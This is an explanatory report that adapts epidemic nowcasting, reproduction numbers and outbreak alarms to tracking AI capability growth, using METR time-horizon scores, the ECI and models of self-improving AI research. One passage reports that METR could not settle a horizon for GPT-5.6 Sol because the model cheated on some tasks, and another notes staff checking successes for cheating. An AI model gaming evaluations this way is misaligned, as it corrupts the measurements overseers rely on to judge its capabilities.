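Outsiders rarely learn when a company first had a working model, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that collects METR's figures, allows one rough estimate of the delay. In a risk report covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and judged that companies' best internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. At METR's estimated doubling time of 129 days, going from 12 to 16 hours would take about 54 days. METR's public log had no figure that high until 8 May, 53 days after the reporting period ended, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17.4 hours. The close match between 54 and 53 days is partly luck, because 16 hours was a minimum and the 95% interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

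Outside reviews take longer still. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Anthropic published its own report in August, and METR's review followed on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered. METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Some evidence is never made public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

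A triangle can't correct for this delay, because a model nobody outside has heard of has no row. A constant delay would at least do no harm to the growth rate. If companies always released models three months after building them, the public frontier would be three months behind but would rise just as fast. A lengthening delay is more serious. Let x(t) be the internal frontier on a logarithmic scale and L(t) the delay. The public frontier is then x(t − L), and its slope is

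x′(t − L) × (1 − L′)

where L′ is how fast the delay is growing. If the delay grows by two months over a year, L′ is 1/6 and the public trend is 17% slower than the internal one. Internal progress could speed up by 20% without changing the public slope at all.

#### From release to a score

METR logs when it adds each model. It says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although the roughly 1,000 test runs should in theory take about a day, because runs break and have to be restarted, and staff check suspicious successes by hand in case the model cheated. The next table puts the log entries beside the release months and horizons that Metavert lists. Metavert gives only the month of release, so the delay between a model's release and its addition is shown as a range.

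| Model | Release | Added by METR | Delay in days | 50% horizon in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 19 December | 19–48 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 4 February | 35–65 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 20 February | 0–19 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 15 April | 46–73 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 10 April | 10–40 | 5.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 8 May | 8–37 | 17.4 |

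In the triangle, one of the six models received its score in its release month, three the month after and two the month after that. The expected cumulative shares would be 17%, 67% and 100%. Six models are far too few to trust these figures, and the 100% is wrong because METR's page also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no time horizon. Dividing by the expected share works only if nearly every missing result is eventually reported, or if the analyst knows how many never will be.

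The pattern then stopped, and when Metavert checked on 6 October, the last entry in the log was still from 8 May. METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, with only 5 of the 228 taking a person 16 hours or more. Kinniment and colleagues published the next estimates on 20 November, using new tasks. Anyone nowcasting from the log up to May would have expected scores within about two months and taken the absence of new scores over the summer as a lack of new models.

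GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears in the log twice, in November 2025 and February 2026, so an analyst has to keep only the first date. New York City did the same with people who took several tests.

#### From first score to revision

On 20 February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March, it corrected the estimate to 12.0 hours after finding a mistake in how it fitted the curve of success against task length. Its software penalised steep curves, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

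The correction for Opus 4.6 equals about 35 days of progress at a doubling time of 129 days, which is small compared with the very wide 95% interval Cotra quoted. But an error that raises the newest scores most also makes growth appear to accelerate, and METR's interval covers uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from mistakes in the fitting.

Most epidemic nowcasts assume that counts only grow as reports arrive. Johnson and colleagues list downward revisions among the problems that still need better methods. A correction for an AI series must be able to raise or lower recent scores, based on how much earlier scores changed after they were first published. METR has revised too few scores to estimate this well.

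Sometimes a revision changes the whole historical series. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's change of tasks in January 2026 made the estimated rate of progress much faster.

The safest approach is to save a dated copy of all the scores at every update. Overton and colleagues had no daily copies of the mpox database, so it was harder for them to tell when each piece of information had arrived. With saved copies, an analyst can compare first scores with first scores, or revised scores with revised ones, and can later test an alarm on the data available at the time.

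### A record is a maximum

An analyst can use the triangle to correct a count of models above a fixed score, but that count can rise simply because weaker developers are catching up. Following the frontier requires the best score, which can't be corrected by dividing it by the share of results reported so far. If the record is 12 hours and 40% of results are in, the true record is not 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 hours. The missing results will either leave the record unchanged or raise it.

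The useful quantity is the chance that an unreported model has already beaten the record. Suppose there are k unreported models, and each has an independent chance q of beating it. One model fails to beat it with probability 1 − q, and all k fail with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k

In the invented example, 15 of April's 25 models had no score yet. If each had a 5% chance of beating the record, there would be a 54% chance (1 − 0.95^15) that the known record was out of date. Based on the interval for April's total, the number of missing models could be anywhere from 5 to 31, which would put that chance between 23% and 80%.

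The same formula can estimate how high the true frontier might be. Suppose each missing model has a 5% chance of exceeding 12 hours and a 1% chance of exceeding 24. Then there is a 54% chance that the frontier is above 12 hours and a 14% chance that it is above 24. A nowcast of the frontier is a set of probabilities like these, including the 46% chance that the known record stands.

In practice q differs between models. If one of the 15 is a leading company's new flagship with a 50% chance of beating the record, and the other 14 have a 1% chance each, the chance that at least one beats it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.99^14, or 57%. Most of that comes from the flagship, so which models are missing matters much more than how many. The models' results may also be correlated. If several developers have adopted the same new training method, their models may all beat the record or all fall short. In the extreme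 case where all the models succeed or fail together, the overall chance is q, however many there are.

When Mythos Preview held the record at about 17.4 hours, three models on METR's list had no time horizon, so k was 3. If each had a 20% chance of beating the record, the chance that at least one did was 49%. The 20% is a guess, and the table above suggests a higher figure, since three of its last five models set a new record when ranked by release date. But METR may have picked models that were likely to do well.

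Taking the maximum also favours errors that raise a score. When several models are about equally good, the one whose score happens to be too high will hold the record. First scores that set records will therefore tend to be too high, even without a mistake like the one METR corrected in March.

### When the delay depends on the result

The calculations so far assume that scores for strong and weak models take equally long to appear. But developers have a reason to publish good results quickly and poor ones late or never. Suppose 30 models come out in April, 10 above the fixed score and 20 below it, and that 60% of the strong models' results appear that month but only 30% of the weak models' do. The analyst then has six results of each kind, which together cover 12 of the 30 models, or 40%. Dividing the six strong results by 40% gives an estimate of 15 strong models, when there are only 10.

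The error affects only the newest months, because older months are complete. It shrinks as each month's remaining results arrive but reappears in the next month, so the latest part of the trend always seems to bend upwards. An alarm using these figures could report an acceleration every month.

Johnson and colleagues found a similar bias for German children under five, whose hospital admissions took an average of 3.7 days to be reported, compared with 5.9 for adults aged 35 to 59. When they applied the national delays to the young children, the nowcasts were too high and the error score more than doubled. The remedy for AI is to estimate the delays from the strong models alone, as in the triangle at the start. Comparing past nowcasts with the final counts would also reveal the bias, because nearly all the nowcasts would be too high.

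METR's log shows weak signs of the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have the longest horizons in the table, and METR scored both fairly quickly. But both came from Anthropic, so the speed may reflect better access to that company's models. METR also tends to prioritise models whose results it needs to assess the risks of AI acting on its own, which would favour capable ones.

Very strong models can also take longer to score, or never get a usable score, because the test can't measure them reliably. Metavert reports that METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

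How a missing score changes the chance that a model has beaten the record depends on whether record-breaking models are scored faster or slower than others. Suppose each of the three unscored models on METR's list had a 20% chance of beating the record at release, and a score appears within a month for 90% of record-breaking models but only 50% of the others. After a month without a score, the chance that a given model has beaten the record falls from 20% to 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 5%. The chance that at least one of the three has done so falls from 49% to 14%. If record-breaking models are harder to score, and only 30% of them get a score within a month, that chance instead rises from 49% to 59%. METR's page doesn't give a reason why each model is unscored, so it is unclear which calculation applies.

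## Estimating the growth rate and the reproduction number

After correcting the newest counts, an analyst estimates how fast they are growing. Estimating R also requires a generation interval, and for AI that requires deciding what a generation is.

### Both estimates from one series

Suppose a disease causes 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 28 and 30 new cases on successive days. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these counts gives a growth rate of 0.19 per day, or a doubling time of 3.7 days.

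R comes from the renewal equation, which treats today's cases as the offspring of earlier ones:

I(t) = R(t) Σ w(u) I(t − u)

I(t) is the number of new cases on day t, and w(u) is the share of infections that happen u days after the infector's own infection. The sum runs over all earlier days and gives the number of cases to expect today if every earlier case caused exactly one more. R is the actual number of new cases today divided by that sum.

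In the invented outbreak, 20% of infections happen after one day, 50% after two and 30% after three, so the expected number for day 7 is 0.2 × 28 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 18 = 21.

| Day | New cases | Expected if R were 1 | R from that day alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 12.0 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 20 | 14.7 | 1.36 |
| 6 | 28 | 17.5 | 1.60 |
| 7 | 30 | 21.0 | 1.43 |

The daily values jump about because the counts are small. Cori, Ferguson and colleagues (2013), in *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics*, therefore treat R as constant over a window of several days and pool the cases in it. They start from a prior, a probability distribution for R before seeing the data, and choose a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the updated distribution is also a gamma. Its shape is a plus the cases in the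 window, and its rate is b plus the expected cases in the window. The estimate of R is the mean of that distribution:

R = (a + cases) ÷ (b + expected cases)

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the prior has a mean of 5 and is very broad. Days 5 to 7 had 78 cases against 53.2 expected, so the estimate of R is 79 ÷ 53.4, or 1.48, with a 95% interval of 1.17 to 1.82. Day 7 alone gives nearly the same estimate, 1.46, but its interval of 0.99 to 2.02 doesn't quite rule out an outbreak that has stopped growing. The precision depends on the number of cases in the window, which is a serious problem for AI series with few data points.

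### How smoothing changes the answer

Cori and colleagues tried four window lengths on the 1918 influenza epidemic in Baltimore. With a one-day window, the estimates varied so much that they could hardly see a trend. A four-week window gave a smooth curve but delayed the date on which R appeared to fall below 1. They settled on one week as a compromise. In a small smallpox outbreak in Kosovo in 1972, where the average interval between successive cases was about 22 days, they had to wait as long as four weeks after the first case for a reasonable estimate.

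Gostic and colleagues recommend the Cori method for real-time use after comparing it with two others on a simulated epidemic, in which R fell abruptly from 2 to 0.8 and later rose to 1.15. Given perfect data, the Cori method followed both changes, because it compares today's cases only with earlier ones. A method by Wallinga and Teunis estimates how many people each day's patients will go on to infect. This depends on cases that haven't happened yet, so without a correction its estimates were always too low at the end of the series. A method by Bettencourt and Ribeiro assumes a shape for the generation interval that didn't fit the simulated disease, and it underestimated R when R was well above 1.

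Cori and colleagues assign each estimate to the last day of its window, although it describes the average over the whole window. Gostic and colleagues would assign it to the middle day instead. This leaves no estimate for the second half of the most recent window, which they think realistically reflects how little anyone knows about the last few days.

AI series would need windows of many months, so the lag would be much longer. Suppose the growth rate of an evenly spaced series suddenly rises, and an analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of the last 12 months of data. The fitted slope will have moved 16% of the way to the new growth rate three months after the change, and halfway after six months.

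Smoothing the counts before estimating R can also bias the estimate. Analysts usually nowcast the recent counts and then estimate R from the nowcast. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (Lison, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) tested this procedure on simulated hospital data in which half the reports took more than a week. The nowcasting step smoothed the counts by assuming that each day's count would, on average, equal the previous day's, which is wrong when an epidemic is growing. The second step then treated the smoothed counts as data. Lison and colleagues avoided the bias by estimating the counts and R in a single model, so that the growth implied by R also shaped the nowcast. *A renewal-equation approach to estimating R_t and infectious disease case counts* (Bajaj, Thompson and Lambert, 2025) estimates the reporting delays together with the counts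 and R. In the earlier smoothing example, an AI count that had jumped to 40 came out as 26. An analyst who calculated the growth rate from the 26 would also be treating a smoothed count as data.

Milando and colleagues describe a comparison of eight approaches on German COVID-19 data. The estimates sometimes differed substantially, mostly because the teams had chosen different generation intervals and smoothing windows.

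### From growth rate to R

If every infection happens exactly T days after the infector's own, the renewal equation shrinks to I(t) = R × I(t − T). Under steady exponential growth at rate r, incidence also multiplies by exp(rT) in T days. The two factors must be equal, so

R = exp(rT)

Real intervals vary. Under exponential growth, I(t − u) equals I(t) × exp(−ru). Putting this into the renewal equation and dividing both sides by I(t) gives

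1 = R Σ w(u) exp(−ru)

Epidemiologists often describe the intervals with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with a single hump or a steady decline. If its mean is T and its variance is κT², its shape is 1/κ and its rate is 1/(κT). Replacing the sum with an integral over that distribution gives (1 + rκT)^(−1/κ), and therefore

R = (1 + rκT)^(1/κ)

As κ approaches zero, all the intervals become equal and the formula turns back into exp(rT). When κ is 1, it becomes 1 + rT. Textbooks had offered both formulas without making clear when to use each. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) showed that they differ only in the assumed shape of the generation interval's distribution.

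The difference can be large. Hepatitis C had a growth rate of about 0.096 a year and a generation interval of around 20 years, so R is 6.8 with the exponential formula and 2.9 with the other. For influenza in 1918, with a growth rate of 0.20 a day and a mean interval of 2.85 days, the formulas give 1.77 and 1.57. Wallinga and Lipsitch got 1.73 when they used intervals observed in Japanese households. The exponential formula always gives the highest R for a given mean interval. When intervals vary, the quick infections start compounding early and more than make up for the slow ones, so a lower R produces the same growth.

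In the seven-day example, the mean interval is 2.1 days, and exp(0.19 × 2.1) is 1.49. Using the actual spread of intervals gives 1.47, and the three-day window gave 1.48.

### Which of the two tells more

Epidemiologists disagree about whether R or the growth rate is more useful to governments. R alone doesn't show how fast an outbreak is growing, since an R of 2 could mean a doubling every five days or every twenty years. But an R of 2 does show that control measures must prevent more than half of all infections to make the outbreak shrink, which can't be worked out from the growth rate alone.

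Supporters of the growth rate also argue that it doesn't depend on a model of transmission. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, think this advantage is smaller than it looks. Daily counts are too noisy to use raw, so estimating a growth rate requires choosing how to smooth them. The sum in the renewal equation also smooths the counts, because it averages past cases using weights from the generation interval.

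Parag and colleagues consider R more informative than the growth rate if those weights are right, because the growth rate can be derived from R. When they set the mean interval a third too short in a simulated Ebola epidemic, their estimates of R shifted, but the growth rates derived from them stayed mostly stable. They recommend publishing both numbers, which is good advice when contact tracers have measured the interval. If the interval is a guess, though, R adds only that guess to the information already in the growth rate.

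### What could count as a generation of AI

Each of the following uses of R is an adaptation for illustration.

#### One user recruiting another

New users of an AI product resemble new cases of a disease, and the generation interval would be the time from when a user joins to when the people they recruit join. A company that uses invitation links could measure this interval directly.

R is difficult to estimate for AI use because many people start using AI because of an advertisement, a news story or an employer's licence. Epidemiologists call the equivalent cases imported. The basic Cori method assumes there are none, although an analyst can adapt it if the imported cases are known. Suppose a product gains 1,000 users in one generation and 1,200 in the next, but the first group invited only 500 of the 1,200. An analyst who counts all 1,200 will calculate an R of 1.2 and conclude that the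 product is spreading by itself. The true R is 0.5, and if the advertising stopped, the number of new users would halve in each generation. The growth rate would correctly describe how fast new sign-ups had been rising, but it would not explain why.

Infrequent data are another obstacle. According to *Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data* (Nash, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023), EpiEstim, the standard software for the Cori method, needs counts and intervals at the same time resolution. The paper extends the software to reconstruct daily cases from coarser totals. If users recruit their friends within days but a company publishes its user numbers every few months, nearly all the daily detail would come from the reconstruction. A single R would also average over groups that recruit at very different rates.

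#### One model release leading to the next

Release dates are public, so this interval is easy to observe, but R is harder to define. A developer typically replaces one flagship model with one successor, so counting releases would give an R of about 1 even if the successor was much better. R therefore has to measure something else, such as the factor by which the time horizon grows from one generation to the next.

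If a generation lasts six months, METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, corresponds to an R of exp(0.693 × 6/7), or 1.8. A doubling every four months gives exp(0.693 × 6/4), or 2.8, which would mean that each generation of models now improves on the last by much more than it used to. But if generations have also shortened, from 6 months to 3.4, R is exp(0.693 × 3.4/4), which is 1.8 again. In that case, each generation brings the same improvement as before, and developers are producing generations faster.

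Rearranging the formula as r = ln R ÷ T shows that the growth rate can rise through a larger R or a shorter generation time, T. It matters which has happened in AI, because the time needed for training and testing limits how short a generation can be. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, points out that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next.

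However, the calculation can't show which route AI has taken, because it has two unknowns and only one measured quantity, r, so the answer depends entirely on the interval assumed.

| Assumed generation | R if the horizon doubles every 7 months | R if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3.4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8.0 |

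Release dates alone don't determine the generation time T, because it also depends on which releases are defined as new generations. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for example, came out about two and a half months apart, and Opus 4.6 could be counted as a new generation or as an update within the same one. If a developer started releasing each improvement in two halves, both T and R would fall, even though the technology and its growth rate hadn't changed.

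Every value in the table is above 1, as it must be for any growing series, so the threshold of 1 doesn't help detect an acceleration. This version of R also doesn't work on the ECI, because the ECI's zero point is arbitrary.

#### AI research improving the next AI

For the feedback loop in which AI research produces better AI, the interval would be the time between an improvement and the extra research it makes possible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that developers can use improved AI software for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

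When gains return by both fast and slow routes, the average interval can give a poor estimate of R. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the gains return after one month and half after 24, and that the series doubles every four months. The renewal equation gives an R of 2.3, but putting the mean interval of 12.5 months into exp(rT) gives 8.7. The slow route contributes very little because the series grows 64-fold in 24 months, so the gains returning from that long ago are tiny compared with current ones.

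The problem of imported cases returns as well. Human researchers and bigger budgets also improve AI, and a benchmark trend lumps their contribution together with the AI's own. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number that tries to isolate the feedback:

R_AI = χa ÷ σ

The model measures capability on a logarithmic scale. A small step in capability could raise research productivity by a proportion a, and χ is the share of that rise that remains after testing, training and deployment. The step also lowers productivity by a proportion σ, because the next step is harder to find. The reproduction number, R_AI, is χa/σ. With invented values of 0.30 for a, two-thirds for χ and 0.25 for σ, R_AI is 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 0.8, and an extra gain fades over successive development cycles. If χ were 1, R_AI would be 1.2 and the extra gain would grow.

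The formula doesn't include the baseline amount of research. More computers or more staff can make AI progress quickly while R_AI stays below 1, so rapid progress alone is not evidence that the feedback is self-sustaining.

Crossing the threshold may also be invisible at first. Suppose R_AI is 1.2, improvements take six months to return to research, and progress is one unit a year. By Burtsev's equations, a small lead over the expected path would take about 16 years to double if nothing else changed. Faster research would shorten the doubling time, but not below 1.9 years unless the delay also got shorter. This is because the growth rate of the lead approaches ln R_AI ÷ delay as research speeds up, the same formula as for epidemics.

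Measuring R_AI at only one company might miss an acceleration across the industry. Burtsev shows that improvements shared between organisations can push the industry's R_AI above 1 while every organisation's own value is below 1. If two similar laboratories each have an R_AI of 0.7 from their own work and gain 0.4 from each other's, the combined value is 1.1.

### The threshold for speeding up

Forethought studied a related threshold for the case where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. In its simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the number of AI researchers that the computers can run. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce. If the next two doublings instead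 take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up.

The threshold depends on the returns to research, k, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Let S be the level of software and E the total effort, with units chosen so that S = E^k. Because AI does the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S, and again we can choose units that make the two equal. Then

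growth rate of S = k × (growth rate of E) = k × S/E = kE^(k − 1)

As E increases, this growth rate rises if k is above 1, stays constant if k is 1, and falls if k is below 1.

R = 1 therefore separates growth from decline, while k = 1 separates growth that speeds up from growth that slows down. In Forethought's first example, the number of AI researchers keeps doubling even though k is below 1. Whether the curve bends up or down on a logarithmic scale depends on k.

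Despite its name, R_AI belongs with k. When it is below 1, capability keeps rising but the feedback no longer adds speed. That still doesn't allow anyone to read it off a chart. If we ignore the delay, Burtsev's model implies

proportional change in speed = growth of baseline research + speed × (χa − σ)

With the invented values above, an R_AI of 0.8 and a speed of one unit a year, the last term is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, a slowdown of 5% a year. If investment raises baseline research by 30% a year, progress still speeds up by 25% a year. An observed acceleration therefore doesn't show that AI has begun to drive its own improvement.

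The existing estimates of k don't settle which side of the threshold AI is on. Forethought cites an analysis by Epoch AI that puts k at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Each doubling takes 18% less time than the one before if k is 1.4, but 19% more if k is 0.8. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. All of these estimates describe human research, and the one for image recognition uses the number of researchers as a proxy for effort. It also measures how efficiently developers can train a system, whereas the simple example depends on how efficiently they can run one.

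Progress could accelerate dramatically at first even if k is below 1. Forethought estimates that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and considers a case where full automation cuts that to one month. If k is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software improves about 30-fold in less than a year. If k is 3, the second doubling takes 19 days instead of 41. An acceleration alarm should respond to the initial jump in both cases, and we could distinguish them only with later data.

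The generation time limits how extreme the growth can become. In Forethought's accelerating example, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach such a vertical asymptote only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, however much each generation improves on the last. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote, and expects any faster-than-exponential phase to end when developers can't shorten the generation time further.

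### Choosing what to monitor

Estimating R makes sense where somebody can observe what caused what. A company that knows which users came by invitation can estimate R for word of mouth and learn whether growth would continue if it stopped advertising. An AI developer could run trials to measure how much its latest model speeds up research, then track how much of the benefit reaches the next model. Together with a measure of how much harder improvements are becoming, this would give a rough R_AI, but outsiders have almost none of the information needed for either estimate.

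An alarm on public capability data should therefore monitor the growth rate of the time horizon, or points per year on the ECI. Analysts should separately record how long developers take to produce each major model, using a definition of "major" fixed in advance. If the growth rate rises while that time stays the same, each generation is bringing larger gains. If both change, analysts can use r = ln R ÷ T to work out how much of the rise comes from developers producing models faster.

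## Setting an alarm and counting its false alarms

A growth rate estimated from noisy data will sometimes rise when the true rate hasn't changed. An alarm is a rule, fixed in advance, for how large a rise has to be before an analyst reports it. A lower threshold catches more real accelerations, and sooner, but produces more false alarms. Epidemiologists have dealt with this trade-off for decades and have measured how often their alarms are wrong.

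### Checking a new figure against its expected range

The simplest alarms predict the next figure from past ones and sound if the real figure is too high. Health authorities in England and Wales have done this since the early 1990s with an algorithm named after the statistician Paddy Farrington. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, describe how it works. Each week, the algorithm uses the previous five years of counts for a disease to predict the current count, allowing for trend and season. It gives less weight to unusually high weeks so that old outbreaks don't inflate the prediction. It then sets an upper limit that the count should exceed only rarely, typically once in 200 weeks, if there is no outbreak. The result is an exceedance score:

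X = (observed − expected) ÷ (upper limit − expected)

If the expected count is 20, the limit is 30 and the observed count is 35, X is (35 − 20) ÷ (30 − 20), or 1.5. Epidemiologists investigate any disease with an X of 1 or more.

The original algorithm raised too many false alarms. It gave too little weight to high counts in the past, and it used only a seven-week window from each year. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012) presented a replacement in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*. To compare the two versions on data with known outbreaks, they split 20 years of real counts into a background series and an outbreak series, moved the outbreaks forward by a year and added the two series back together. The old algorithm raised a false alarm in 1.63% of weeks and detected 57% of outbreaks. Two forms of the new one had false-alarm rates of 0.76% and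 0.87%, and detected 51% and 53% of outbreaks. An agency monitoring all 959 diseases in the test would get 7 or 8 false alarms a week instead of about 16.

To adapt this to AI, an analyst would fit a line to past record scores on the ECI and check whether each new record falls above the expected range. In an invented example, the trend predicts a score of 160 on a model's release date, with an upper limit of 164. A score of 166 would give an X of 1.5. A single high score could be a one-off jump, so the analyst would need several before concluding that the growth rate had risen.

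The expected value has to include the trend. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) tested 21 algorithms on simulated outbreaks. After adjustment for other differences, false alarms were 2.75 times as common in series with a rising trend, because some of the algorithms ignore trends. Those algorithms would be no use on AI series, which nearly always rise.

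### Adding up small deviations

An expected-range alarm judges each figure separately, so it can miss a run of figures that are all slightly high. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds them up. Let z be the latest deviation from the expected value, measured in standard deviations. The running sum S is

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − k)

The allowance k makes the sum fall back towards zero when deviations are small. The alarm sounds when S reaches a chosen level h. The calculation below uses an allowance of 0.5, an alarm level of 3 and five invented deviations.

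| Observation | Deviation | Deviation minus 0.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

The alarm sounds at the fifth observation, although no single deviation is large enough to be surprising.

Designers often choose k and h using the *average run length*, which the documentation for the statistical software SAS defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, the settings above give a false alarm about once every 120 observations and take about 6 observations to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation. Raising h to 5 reduces false alarms to about one every 940 observations, but detection then takes about 10 observations.

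These figures assume that the analyst knows the true baseline, which is unrealistic for AI. A CUSUM is good at detecting small persistent deviations, including those caused by errors in the estimated baseline. Suppose the estimated trend is slightly too shallow, so that the deviations grow by 0.05 with each observation even though progress is steady. Without any noise, the running sum would still pass 3 at the 21st observation.

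CUSUMs also performed badly in Bédubourg and Le Strat's test. The table shows four of their 21 methods. "Bayes 2" is another expected-range method.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Outbreaks detected | Weekly alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 58.3% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 56.9% | 45.0% |
| Bayes 2 | 9.4% | 80.8% | 25.0% |
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 80.5% | 9.5% |

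On ideal data, the CUSUM's settings would produce a false alarm roughly once in ten years. On simulated counts with trends, seasonal patterns and extra variance, the alarm was on in 44% of the weeks without an outbreak. A version that took its expected counts from a regression model did no better. Even the improved Farrington algorithm had twice the false-alarm rate it was designed for.

In *Applying normalized p-control charts for early detection of local COVID-19 outbreaks*, Foox, Yamin and colleagues (2026) found a similar false-alarm rate for a CUSUM, 42%, on real data from 241 areas of Israel. A chart based on a weighted average of past values had a false-alarm rate of only 12.4%, but it caught 42% of outbreaks, while the CUSUM caught 73%. However, in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008) found that a CUSUM applied to a model's prediction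 errors clearly beat three standard alarms. Bédubourg and Le Strat used recommended or default settings, so their result may be partly due to tuning. An analyst using a CUSUM on AI data should therefore measure its false-alarm rate on realistic simulated series instead of relying on the theoretical rate.

### Comparing the slopes on either side of a break

The third type of alarm tests for a change in the growth rate. It fits two joined straight lines to the series, finds the date where a bend fits best, and divides the slope after that date by the slope before it. The alarm sounds if this ratio is above a threshold. Ho and colleagues tested this rule on artificial data in the paper on which the ECI is based.

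They first invented a history of AI in which they knew every model's true capability. In their example, 600 models come out at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises in a straight line until the start of 2027 and then rises faster. Each model's capability also has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.05 units, roughly a month of progress at the historical pace. The difficulty of 30 invented benchmarks rises at a constant rate throughout.

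The next step was to hide the true capabilities. Ho and colleagues turned them into benchmark scores, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and dropped scores below 5% or above 95%. They then estimated the capabilities from the remaining scores, as they would with real data, and applied the slope rule mainly to the frontier models. They repeated this with accelerations of two, four and eight times, with noise from half to four times the baseline level, and with either all models or only a quarter of them speeding up. (The paper's appendix gives somewhat different settings, including a share of 10% instead of 25%, so it is unclear exactly which runs produced the results.)

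The rule detected a doubled pace within two to three months when all models accelerated and the noise was moderate. Noise mattered most, and detection took 4.1 times as long on average at the highest noise level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when a quarter did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, which surprised Ho and colleagues.

They then ran the rule on data with no acceleration, and it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. This may also explain why an eightfold acceleration was no easier to detect than a doubling. If random noise often pushes the ratio over the threshold, many of the early detections would have happened without any acceleration, and their timing would not depend on the size of the acceleration.

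Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Epoch AI's summary of the research gives the two-to-three-month figure without the false-alarm rate, but it does mention that real accelerations may be more gradual than the sharp bend in the simulations. The simulated scores also had no reporting delay, so a real alarm would come later.

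On real scores, Ho and colleagues used a threshold ratio of 2, which the 2024 acceleration narrowly missed. If the pace has truly doubled and the estimates are unbiased, the measured ratio will still fall below 2 about half the time, however much data there is. An alarm meant to catch a doubling therefore needs a threshold below 2, but noise will cross a lower threshold more often.

### Searching for a break and looking again

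Part of the 38% probably comes from letting the rule choose the date of the break. Suppose an index has a constant trend of about 2 points a quarter, and random variation produces gains of 2, 3, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 3. An analyst who decided beforehand to compare the first four quarters with the last four would find average gains of 2.0 and 2.25, a ratio of 1.1. An analyst who tries every date will choose the end of the sixth quarter, where the averages are 1.8 and 3.0 and the ratio is 1.6, because that split makes the random variation look most like an acceleration.

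The search is most misleading near the end of the series, the part an early-warning system has to monitor. A slope fitted to 4 evenly spaced points has a standard error about eight times as large as one fitted to 16. Short final segments therefore produce the most extreme ratios by chance.

The analyst can correct for this by simulating many steady series with realistic noise, running the whole search on each, and recording the highest ratio from each. For example, if 5% of the steady series reach a ratio of 2.4, a threshold of 2.4 has a false-alarm rate of 5% for a single search. A threshold calculated for a break on a known date would be too low.

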